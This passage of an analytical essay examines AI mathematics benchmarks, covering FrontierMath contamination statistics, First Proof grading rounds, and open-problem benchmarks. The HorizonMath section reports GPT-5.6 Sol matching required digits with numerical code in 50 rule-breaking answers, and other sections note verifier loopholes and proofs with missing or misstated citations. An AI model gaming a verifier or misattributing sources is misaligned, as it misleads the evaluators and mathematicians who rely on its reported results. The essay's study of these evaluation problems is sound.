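Adding the probabilities of 11 through 15 gives 0.020. The standard two-sided test also counts splits in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, which brings the total to 0.027. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 Pro gives 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A small value would normally count as evidence of a difference, but this difference is the opposite of what memorisation would produce, because memorising solutions cannot make a model worse at those problems. Epoch AI therefore saw "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that it solved eight problems across two runs, five of them held out, when an even spread would have given about three.

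The gap may be due to chance, or the 20 held-out problems may simply be easier, which could hide a real benefit from access. Agreement between the models does not settle this, since they all faced the same 48 problems and an easier held-out set would help each one. A better check would be to test a model from a company that never had the solutions, such as Claude. If Claude also did far better on the 20 held-out problems, their difficulty would explain the difference, and subtracting Claude's gap from GPT's would give an estimate of the effect of access.

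Twenty problems are also too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of Tier 4 without help, but its developer's access doubles its success on the 28 problems with known solutions. It solves 14 of those and five of the 20 held-out ones, so its overall score is 19 out of 48, or 40%, instead of 25%. Even a one-sided Fisher test, which tests only for an advantage on the accessible problems, gives a p-value of 0.07. An inflation of 15 points could therefore fail to reach statistical significance.

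In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the held-out problems than on the others, as it would if it had memorised some of the others. The gap is not statistically significant, but the approximate 95% interval is wide, running from a 4-point advantage on the held-out problems to a 25-point advantage on the others. If the held-out score is the model's true ability, its overall score of 50% is about eight points too high. However, Besiroglu and colleagues explain that Epoch AI withheld solutions at random from the last batch of problems, and that batch may have been harder than the earlier ones, which could account for some of the gap. Comparing the held-out problems with the rest of the same batch would avoid this problem.

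All of these runs came before the June 2026 correction. If faulty problems were more common among the 28 accessible ones in Tier 4, they would have lowered the score on those 28 and hidden an advantage. Faulty answers could in principle also reveal memorisation, because a model that had memorised a wrong stored answer would pass a problem that a model working out the right answer would fail.

Other evidence counts against memorisation as an explanation for the high scores. GPT-5.2 Pro was among the first models to solve a problem contributed by the mathematician Joel Hass. Hass then suggested a harder formulation, for which no stored solution could have leaked, and the model solved that too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 36 of the 41 corrected Tier 4 problems, although Anthropic had no access to the solutions. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 41. The revision removed seven private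 problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems must remain. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to them, Astra solved at least 12 problems whose solutions it could not have got from the benchmark's owner.

Access may still have added some points to the scores of earlier OpenAI models. This matters most when two models have similar scores, because access alone could explain a five-point lead for a developer that has the solutions over one that doesn't.

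### What a developer can learn without the solutions

To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the problems to the servers of the company that runs it. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its own software ran into technical trouble, and submitted all 48 private Tier 4 problems, including the 20 held-out problems that OpenAI was not supposed to have. It had tested GPT-5 Pro in the same way. The statements of the held-out problems had therefore passed through OpenAI's systems at least twice by the time GPT-5.4 Pro attempted them. Even earlier, the contributors, who avoided ordinary email for fear of leaks, had sent material through those systems when they tested their drafts on o4-mini.

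This does not mean that anyone at OpenAI extracted the problems or trained on them. Someone would have had to find 20 questions among an enormous number of conversations, and an employee might have reported it. But the protection depends on the company's conduct, not on a physical barrier. Companies can promise to delete what they receive. For example, OpenAI offers "zero data retention" to eligible customers who connect their own software to its models, but customers cannot directly check that it keeps this promise.

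An evaluator can avoid sending problems to the developer if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because another company can then run the model. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers run by the company Fireworks "for data security". Requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which made the score less precise. Evaluators can't do this with closed models like Claude and GPT unless the developer agrees to a special arrangement.

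A problem statement is still useful to a developer without its solution, though less so. Specialists can typically solve the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in hours or days, so a company could pay mathematicians to solve the 53 held-out ones. It could also write practice problems on the same topics, or have a strong model attempt each question many times and train a new model on the most common answer, though that answer would sometimes be wrong. A developer could do any of this without the answer file and truthfully say that it had never seen the held-out solutions.

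Scores also leak information, because a company that has the problems and solutions can test every version of a model on them, just as it can on a public benchmark. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI might have used FrontierMath to validate a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of another model's reasoning. A better grader would then improve the final model without any FrontierMath problem entering that model's training data.

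By a rough calculation, a developer could gain about 6 percentage points simply by releasing its best-scoring version. Suppose it has 20 versions, each with an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 237 accessible problems. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would typically score about 56%. On fresh problems, the chosen version would average about 50%. But with only 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is nearly 8 points, so a 6-point drop could easily be due to chance. Real versions of a model resemble each other more than this, which makes the effect smaller, though a developer may also compare many more than 20.

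The verbal agreement does not rule out this kind of use, because OpenAI had the problems for evaluation and comparing versions of a model is evaluation. Epoch AI could have limited the practice by keeping the solutions to itself and grading a small number of submissions for OpenAI. A company that gets one score for each finished model can use a test to guide development far less than a company that can test every experimental version overnight.

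### Why web search is allowed

Epoch AI permits web search on FrontierMath in principle, but its standard set-up does not include it. Allowing search makes more sense here than on a public benchmark, where a search agent may find the answer file. FrontierMath's problems are not public, so a model cannot look up the answer to the question as posed, and mathematicians also consult the literature when they work.

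Search may make a considerable difference to scores on private problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs by various models on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Together, the runs solved 165 of them. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the pool with a search tool, solved 14 that no other model solved, while 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Epoch AI thinks search is the likely reason, because some of the problems require adapting rather obscure results. The comparison doesn't isolate search, though, because ChatGPT Agent was also a different model in a different harness, and OpenAI conducted the agent's 16 runs itself, with Epoch AI grading the answers.

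An unpublished problem can also have a published solution that its author doesn't know about. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently used a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, to skip much of the intended work. Nobody had leaked the problem, but a way around most of its difficulty was already public. Finding the right old paper is a useful research skill, and a mathematician who did so would deserve some credit, but it isn't the skill the author meant to test.

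### What secrecy costs

Keeping problems private also makes a score harder to interpret. In early 2025, Glazer had the full reasoning from a successful run of o3-mini, another OpenAI model. During the run, the model held a long internal dialogue and caught many of its own errors. Glazer could not publish the reasoning without revealing the problems, so Epoch AI planned to publish comments from the problems' authors instead.

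Glazer came to doubt that the secrecy was worth the trouble. He suggested following the example of the Mathematical Olympiad by collecting 30 new problems in a month, testing all the models at once, and then publishing everything. The problems would need to stay secret only until the test ended, and anyone could check them afterwards. The main obstacle is getting enough problems. At the $7,500 that Epoch AI paid for a Tier 4 problem, 30 a month would cost $2.7 million a year, and as models improve, it gets harder to find problems they can't already solve.

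## What is gained by using problems that are solved but unpublished?

First Proof comes close to the scheme Glazer proposed. Its organisers collect ten new problems, keep the solutions secret until AI systems have attempted them, then publish everything and retire the set. The problems are by-products of research rather than questions written for a test. Mathematicians often prove a lemma months before they post the paper that contains it, and in the meantime they know the answer but nobody else can look it up.

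### Why the organisers wanted unposted proofs

Current models search the literature well and can restate a problem in the language of another field, so a correct proof may show only that a model found the right paper. To separate solving from searching, Abouzaid and colleagues chose questions whose answers, as far as they knew, had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. They left internet search on because mathematicians use it too, and because switching it off would not remove the large part of the literature already in a model's training data.

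A finished proof also shows that a problem can be solved. If a model fails on a lemma that a mathematician proved in five pages, the lemma's difficulty is a weak explanation for the failure. Because experts grade the answers, the organisers can ask for proofs, whereas FrontierMath problems must have a number or expression as the answer.

Ten of the eleven organisers contributed one question each to the first round. They uploaded encrypted solutions on February 5, 2026 and released the readable versions on February 13. Because of the early upload, the organisers could not quietly change a solution after seeing what the models produced.

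### February: an experiment open to anyone

Anyone could attempt the questions during the week before the solutions came out. The organisers called the round an experiment rather than a benchmark. They asked entrants to share complete transcripts, but they did not enforce any rules or formally grade the answers.

They also tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, the best public models at the time. According to Scientific American, only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct, and related work had already been published on both. Question 9 extends a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024, from arrays with three indices to arrays with four. Question 10 asks for a fast way to solve a large system of equations. Its contributor, Tammy Kolda, found the model's method faster than her own, then searched the web and traced the main idea to an earlier paper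 that the model had not cited. Question 1 had partly leaked, because Martin Hairer had once put a rough sketch of the proof on his homepage. ChatGPT cited the sketch as though it were a detailed proof and added nothing to it.

Three of the ten questions had some trace in public, although the people who chose them knew the fields as well as anyone. The failures on Question 2 were also informative. The question is whether a single function works for every member of a large family. In some attempts the model picked a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. A yes-or-no test would have counted those attempts as correct.

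OpenAI entered an unreleased model and published ten attempts at midnight Pacific time on February 14. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of them (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had initially believed its answer to question 2 was correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The company also disclosed that it had run the model "with limited human supervision". Staff prompted several versions of the model during training and sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising. The newsletter siliconreckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, called this strictly against the project's rules. The paper that posed the questions is less strict. It describes the aim as testing systems "without an expert in the loop" but only asks entrants to share their transcripts.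 The five answers are decent evidence that the model could prove research lemmas, but they are poor evidence of how many it would have proved alone, because staff helped choose which strategies to retry. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported that OpenAI later updated its report and believed a simple prompting strategy could now replace the human suggestions, though the human solutions were online by then.

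Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system built for mathematics. Question 7, about the symmetries of certain high-dimensional spaces, shows how hard it was to say what an entrant had achieved. Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed the question, rejected the answers from the organisers' own tests because they relied on only two properties of the spaces. A known example has both properties but violates the conclusion, so no argument that uses only those properties can work. Aletheia produced two answers, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden error about multiplicity. Whether Aletheia solved question 7 depends on whether one good answer out of two counts, which nobody had decided in advance.

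By the Harvard Mathematics Department's count, the entrants' AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. Some of the other answers were nearly impossible to vet, and it was often unclear how much of the work the mathematicians had done.

### June: the organisers run the systems

For the second round, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation, recruited outside contributors and ran every test themselves. Contributors supplied a complete proof of at most eight pages, which an independent expert checked. Before the test, contributors also described in writing what was new in the proof and how difficult they had found it.

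Before settling on the problems, the contributors tried them on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. These tests ran under zero data retention, whereas in the February pre-tests Google had kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30, and possibly longer in some cases. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on the stricter terms, so the organisers could not find out how it would do.

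These precautions matter less than they would for FrontierMath, because First Proof uses each problem once. A company receives the questions when its model attempts them, and the test is over before the company could train a new model on them. Seeing the questions can therefore help a company only if they leak before the test.

Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems that used publicly available models and whose surrounding code they could publish. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no human input and no limit on computing. The organisers started each system on a fresh rented machine with internet access, collected the output, and later published the proofs, the logs and the referees' reports.

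*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the round, points out that the rule allowing only public models kept Aletheia out. The rule would also exclude an in-house model like the one OpenAI used in February. The June results therefore describe models that a mathematician with enough money could use at the time, and the companies may have had better ones.

Thirty referees graded the 39 answers, with two or three referees for each answer. They saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger in place of the systems' names. They rated each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection, and the first two ratings counted as passes. An error called for only minor revisions if a competent specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however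 badly it was written or referenced.

| System | Main model | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together the systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the bare OpenAI model and succeeded on the same five. ProofCouncil succeeded on two that no other system did, but it returned nothing on problem 6, because OpenAI's service kept failing until time ran out. The bare model solved that problem essentially without flaws, so the organisers think ProofCouncil would probably have solved it too. This explains why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with "six or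 seven". Technical faults also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls.

Referees split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists their individual recommendations, about 100 in total. Their judgments were not wholly independent, since they met in person and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, but journal referees often disagree more than this.

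An answer could pass without fully solving the problem. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors had proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that it holds up to 1/3, and that proving this may be about as hard as a conjecture that has stood for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of fractions that appears to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, which seems fair, but the answer passed as a good partial result on a question that nobody has fully answered.

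The contributors' statements make it possible to compare the systems' results with human effort:

| Problem | Time the contributors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random differential equations) | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
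| 6 (lattices) | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

How long a problem took mathematicians is a poor predictor of whether AI systems can solve it. Two systems produced essentially flawless proofs of a result that had taken two mathematicians months, but none solved a problem that had taken Larry Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced Guth's result from a "quoted theorem" that was almost identical to the problem and does not appear in the Guth paper it cited.

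### October: nine out of ten

The third round raised the limit on the human proofs to twelve pages and tested five systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for the academic harness MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege (running on Claude Opus 5.5), and none for Humanize (running on the open-weight model Kimi K3). ProofCouncil missed only a problem about geodesic boundaries. Astra, one of the models ProofCouncil calls, solved it on its own, so every problem had at least one correct answer.

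First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each answered two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if it is credited with the June problem it lost to the service failure; its recorded passes rose by three. The models, the problems, the permitted length and the scoring had all changed since June, so neither number cleanly measures progress. The fall in cost is easier to interpret. A full run of OpenAI's model dropped from $117 to $36, and ProofCouncil's from about $3,200 to $1,888. ProofCouncil still cost 52 times as much as OpenAI's model, Astra, for two more correct answers, and the organisers worry that access to computing could become a barrier to basic mathematical research.

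Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that expects to be right with probability *p* then gains 2*p* − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Leaving a problem blank can spare a mathematician days of looking for the error in a false proof. But the headline count of correct answers doesn't reflect this benefit, because neither a blank nor a wrong answer adds to it.

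Attribution had improved since June, but only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

Every answer from Humanize, a harness running the open model Kimi K3, had major errors. The answers cost about $2,000 in total. Reviewers judged the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months. A gap of nine problems is too large to dismiss, but the round tested only one open model in one harness, so it can't show how much of the gap was due to Kimi K3 and how much to Humanize. The next round, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out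 how they fail.

### Who pays

The February round had no funding. For the later rounds, the organisers requested unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems they were considering, and both OpenAI and Anthropic donated. The money goes towards creating and grading the problems, including modest research funding for the referees, but not to the editorial board or the directors. The June contributors agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.

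Donations from the companies being tested still give the organisers a reason to please them. But the arrangement is much better than FrontierMath's, where the sponsor owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. A First Proof donor sees the questions when its model attempts them and the solutions when everyone else does. A rival who suspects favouritism can read each proof and the referees' reports.

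### The Möbius band problem

None of these safeguards helps when a published idea solves an unpublished problem. The clearest case is problem 2 of the June round, which Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed.

A Möbius band is a strip of paper with a half-twist and its ends joined. A very short strip cannot be joined this way. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that a strip one unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to form a Möbius band. Schwartz worked on the conjecture off and on for about four years and published a proof in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025.

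His problem for First Proof replaces the paper with a surface made of flat triangles. Each triangle has one edge on the border of the strip, and the map into space shortens that edge and lengthens the other two. The task is to prove that √3 is again the exact limit. Schwartz's theorem does not apply, because it concerns surfaces that bend without stretching. He wrote before the test that a system would have to either invent its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument.

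The key step is to show that two straight segments *A* and *B*, each running across the strip, form the bar and stem of a T in space, lying in one plane at right angles without crossing. The rest takes a few lines of geometry. Let β be the length of the band, and let *b* be the distance along the strip between the endpoints of *A*, so that *A* has length √(1 + *b*²). Cutting the band along *A* gives a trapezoid whose two borders have lengths β + *b* and β − *b*. In the finished band, the two cut sides are the same segment, so each border runs from one end of the bar to the other.

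The stem is more than one unit long, so its far end is more than one unit from the line of the bar. One of the borders has to go out to that point and back. A path that joins the ends of a bar of length *w* and reaches a distance *h* from its line has length at least √(*w*² + 4*h*²), which here exceeds √(5 + *b*²). The other border only has to join the ends of the bar, so it is longer than √(1 + *b*²). If the far end lies on the border of length β + *b* (otherwise, change the sign of *b*), then

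β > √(5 + *b*²) − *b*  and  β > √(1 + *b*²) + *b*

As *b* grows, the first bound falls and the second rises. They meet at *b* = 1/√3, where both equal √3. So β is greater than √3 whatever *b* is.

The calculation requires that the segments *A* and *B* get no shorter and the borders get no longer. Paper satisfies both conditions because it does not stretch, and the new triangles are designed to satisfy them, so the old argument carries over well. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might spend years on the problem.

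ProofCouncil, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all solved the problem by following Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of it line by line, even keeping the labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, but didn't cite it. UCLA's harness cited two older authors but not Schwartz, and a referee, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" in the bibliography. ChatGPT cited the paper, but only as background to the second half of the proof, which constructs bands with lengths close to √3. All three proofs were rated as needing minor revisions, although the organisers note that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper outright for borrowing as ProofCouncil did. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem directly, as if the triangles did not stretch, and failed.

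The three solutions involved some real mathematics. The systems recognised which paper mattered and rebuilt its argument for a different kind of surface, and ProofCouncil's six-triangle construction for the second half surprised the referees. But the idea that had eluded mathematicians for almost 50 years was already in print. Using a problem whose solution hasn't been posted therefore rules out copying the answer, but it doesn't show how much of the thinking the model did. A referee who knows the literature can judge that for each proof, but it can't be read from the score, because all three answers count as passes, just like ProofCouncil's original solution to problem 5.

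One aim of the pre-test was to remove such problems, which a nearby published proof would settle. Problem 2 stayed in because the models failed on it in April, but stronger systems with more time solved it a month later. Whether a proof counts as nearby depends on how far a model can extend an argument, so a pre-test on older models will keep underestimating what newer ones can do with published work.

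Having a published argument to adapt does not guarantee success either. The contributor of problem 10 described its solution as a translation of a published argument about groups into the theory of von Neumann algebras, and no system passed. Still, according to 王, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, suspects that the systems failed on some problems because these were further from published work in direction and methods, not necessarily because they were harder. The table of human effort fits that view.

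### How the choice of problems affects the score

Abouzaid and colleagues' questions passed through several filters, so their February paper goes too far in describing them as a sample from the true distribution of what mathematicians are working on.

Some selection steps make the set harder. Suppose earlier models can solve 30 of 100 lemmas, and the organisers drop those 30. A new model that solves the same 30 and half of the other 70 can solve 65% of the original lemmas, but it will score about 50% on the test. In June, the organisers reported dropping only two candidates at the pre-test, both because a model had found that the result followed quickly from the literature. Their earlier request for problems that need a nonstandard insight was probably the bigger filter. February's selection was milder. The organisers tried about 20 questions and removed those with an existing answer, but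 they did not require that models fail.

Pre-testing can also distort comparisons between systems. None of the models tested in April solved any of the ten June problems. One of those models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which Momus runs. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers had not been able to pre-test. Momus was therefore tested only on problems that its own base model had already failed to solve, whereas only weaker models related to GPT-5.5 Pro had failed on them. Momus's single pass is partly a result of this selection, in addition to its technical faults.

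Other selection rules also make the set easier. The human proof had to fit into five pages in February, eight in June and twelve in October, and February's questions also had to be clear to a model from a one-page statement. Much of mathematics doesn't meet these conditions, so a high score is evidence only about short, self-contained results.

### The price of ten problems

A typical mathematician can supply only a few suitable problems a year, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, and each can be used for only one test. Ten problems per round are too few for fine distinctions. A single failure of OpenAI's service changed ProofCouncil's June result by ten percentage points, and chance adds further uncertainty.

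Grading also limits these tests. In June, judging 39 answers took 30 specialists, who met at Harvard for two days. Adding systems or repeating runs multiplies that work, so each system gets one attempt, and nobody knows how much its score would vary on a second.

Once the solutions are published, later scores on the problems are weaker evidence of a system's ability, as a rerun by Jiang and colleagues illustrates. Some members of their UCLA group had entered the June round. In September, three months after the solutions went online, the group ran a new harness on the June problems. It recorded ten passes out of ten, compared with five for the UCLA entry in June. The team blocked web access, but one of the ten was a partial result, two runs continued without a time limit, and a language model accepted the proofs in place of referees. The newer base model may also have been trained on the published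 solutions. The same harness recorded nine solutions on the October problems, but again no expert had graded them.

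## Do benchmarks of open problems escape contamination?

First Proof's organisers have to find new problems for every round and keep the solutions secret until the test is over. An open problem needs no such protection, because there is no solution to leak. The argument for testing models on open problems has three steps:

1. Nobody has solved the problem.
2. Therefore no model can have memorised a solution.
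3. Therefore a model that solves the problem has produced new mathematics.

Another advantage of open problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, is that success on them directly measures whether AI can advance a field. Success on difficult problems with known answers measures this only indirectly.

### From "open" to "new"

The first step can fail because "open" usually means that the person who keeps the list knows of no solution. Much of the AI work on open problems has drawn on a single list, Bloom's website of 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of them, including number 397. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), that problem turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad.

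A few forgotten solutions can account for most of a model's successes on a list of open problems, because finding an old solution is often easier than inventing a new one. Suppose a list has 700 problems, and 35 of them (5%) have published solutions that its keeper missed. If a model finds 14 of those solutions (40%) and solves about 7 of the other 665 problems (1%), about two-thirds of its successes are old results.

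Google DeepMind tried 700 Erdős problems labelled open and recorded 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* argues that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving open problems, because the successes include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

A problem may also be open because hardly anyone has tried it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) gathered 717 records of AI use on open problems, and 36 of them concern problems posed in 2026.

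The second step is true only of complete solutions. A model may have memorised every ingredient of a proof without having seen anyone combine them. Erdős problem 728, for instance, was open but minor, and it could be solved with known methods. In the editors' commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom explains that there are many such opportunities because mathematicians specialise so heavily that gaps remain between things different people already know, and that AI has proved very good at filling these gaps. His example is the unit distance problem, which asks how often the distance 1 can occur among a given number of points in the plane. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about it in May 2026, using deep results from a branch of number theory that combinatorialists had not been using.

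If nobody else has a solution and the grading is right, a model that solves the problem has proved a new theorem, but it may not have used a new idea. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. Bloom therefore wants experts to read each solution and ask whether its methods also solve other problems.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

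An open problem has no known answer to compare a model's answer with, but some open problems can still be graded because they ask for an object that is hard to find and easy to check. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square array of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed array by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2 to the power 446,224 possible arrays, far too many to try them all.

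Epoch AI released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 with 14 problems of this type. The set had grown to 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik judges how notable they are. Even problems in the lowest category, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on them.

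Each problem has its own verifier. Some problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test completely. For these, the model must supply an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

The benchmark has no percentage score, because Epoch AI removes each problem once somebody solves it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first problem solved by AI, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark altogether because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. That may be right, since a question from 2019 fails the ten-year rule. But Epoch AI had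 presented the benchmark as a way to establish how interesting each problem was before anyone solved it, so that nobody could play down a solution afterwards.

Two larger results followed in August: a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetry group M₂₃. The contributor had rated the polynomial a "major advance". Both were hard to classify because people and AI had worked on them together. According to its change log, Epoch AI credited the polynomial to humans because one of its discoverers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. It provisionally credited the matrix to AI, based on a report that named three people and Claude. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", and advised anyone who needs a two-way split to count those solutions as AI's. The old rule had counted them as human,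 so a tally of AI solutions can rise without any new mathematics.

In July, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a way to tell whether a knot can be undone by changing a single crossing, and its contributor had rated a solution as a "breakthrough". Litt warns that some verifiers may check a weaker condition than the intended problem requires, or contain loopholes that a model could find.

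Some of the problems are probably impossible as posed. A program can confirm that an object has the required property, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% and probably less than 40% have no solution that the verifier could accept. In a set of 50, that is between 5 and 20 problems, so even a perfect system might solve only 30, and failure on any single problem would be weak evidence about a system's ability. Epoch AI left out searches that mathematicians agree are hopeless, such as the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis.

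Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but by September 2026 only OpenAI had done so. This differs from OpenAI's access to the original FrontierMath, because a verifier for an open problem contains no solution to memorise. Epoch AI also owns the new benchmark outright. Still, a buyer can test thousands of candidates and use the results to guide a search or train a model, and it has more chances to accidentally find a loophole. If OpenAI solves a problem that its competitors do not, the solution would still be real, but the extra feedback could be part of the reason OpenAI found it.

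### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark that has 113 problems, up from 101 in an earlier version. All its verifiers are public. AI agents searched the literature for candidate problems, and human experts narrowed the list. Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that is known only as a decimal. The others ask for an object that nobody has found or an improvement on a published record.

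GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score, with 13 of 113 problems solved, or 11.5%. Seven of the 13 were among the ten calibration problems, which have known solutions. The other six were among the 103 unsolved problems, a score of about 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already found solutions to three of those six. Experts in the relevant fields have checked all six solutions.

One of these results shows how little "unsolved" can mean. A 2024 physics paper expressed a constant, roughly 1.77425, as an integral and gave no simpler formula. GPT-5.4 Pro found one:

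Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and about a page of derivation from standard identities confirms it. The result is new, but there is no sign that anyone had tried and failed to find it.

For problems of this type, the verifier compares at most 20 digits. Agreement to 20 digits does not prove that two numbers are equal. For example, *e* raised to the power π√163 differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree to more than 20 digits. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a matching formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it. They also show the model no more than five digits, which makes it harder to fit a formula to the answer.

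A model can match the digits without finding a formula, by submitting code that computes the integral numerically. A second language model screens the submissions for such tricks. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it gave ten acceptable answers and 50 that had the right digits but broke the rules. Without the screening, its score would have been about 53% instead of 9%. The headline result therefore depends heavily on the second model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this model sometimes rejects acceptable answers and sometimes accepts ones that break the rules.

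Neither benchmark can include the many open problems that call for a proof of a general statement. This omission seems to matter, because Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Romik had predicted that summer that, for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would consist mainly of counterexamples and rare objects, which would have made the omission minor.

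### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, can include general statements because it requires formal proofs. A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, and a program accepts only a complete proof of the exact statement. True and false conjectures are therefore equally usable. The only impossible tasks would be conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms of mathematics.

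Bloom, who chose the conjectures from his website, had objected to using the whole list as a benchmark, partly because people had worked much harder on some of its problems than on others. But he called AI's solutions to three famous problems on the list, including the one about unit distances, a watershed. For the new set, he chose only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he told Epoch AI that AI had previously solved only about three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

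The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems. One problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value is a separate conjecture. A proof that the answer is 5 would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add more than four percentage points to a model's score.

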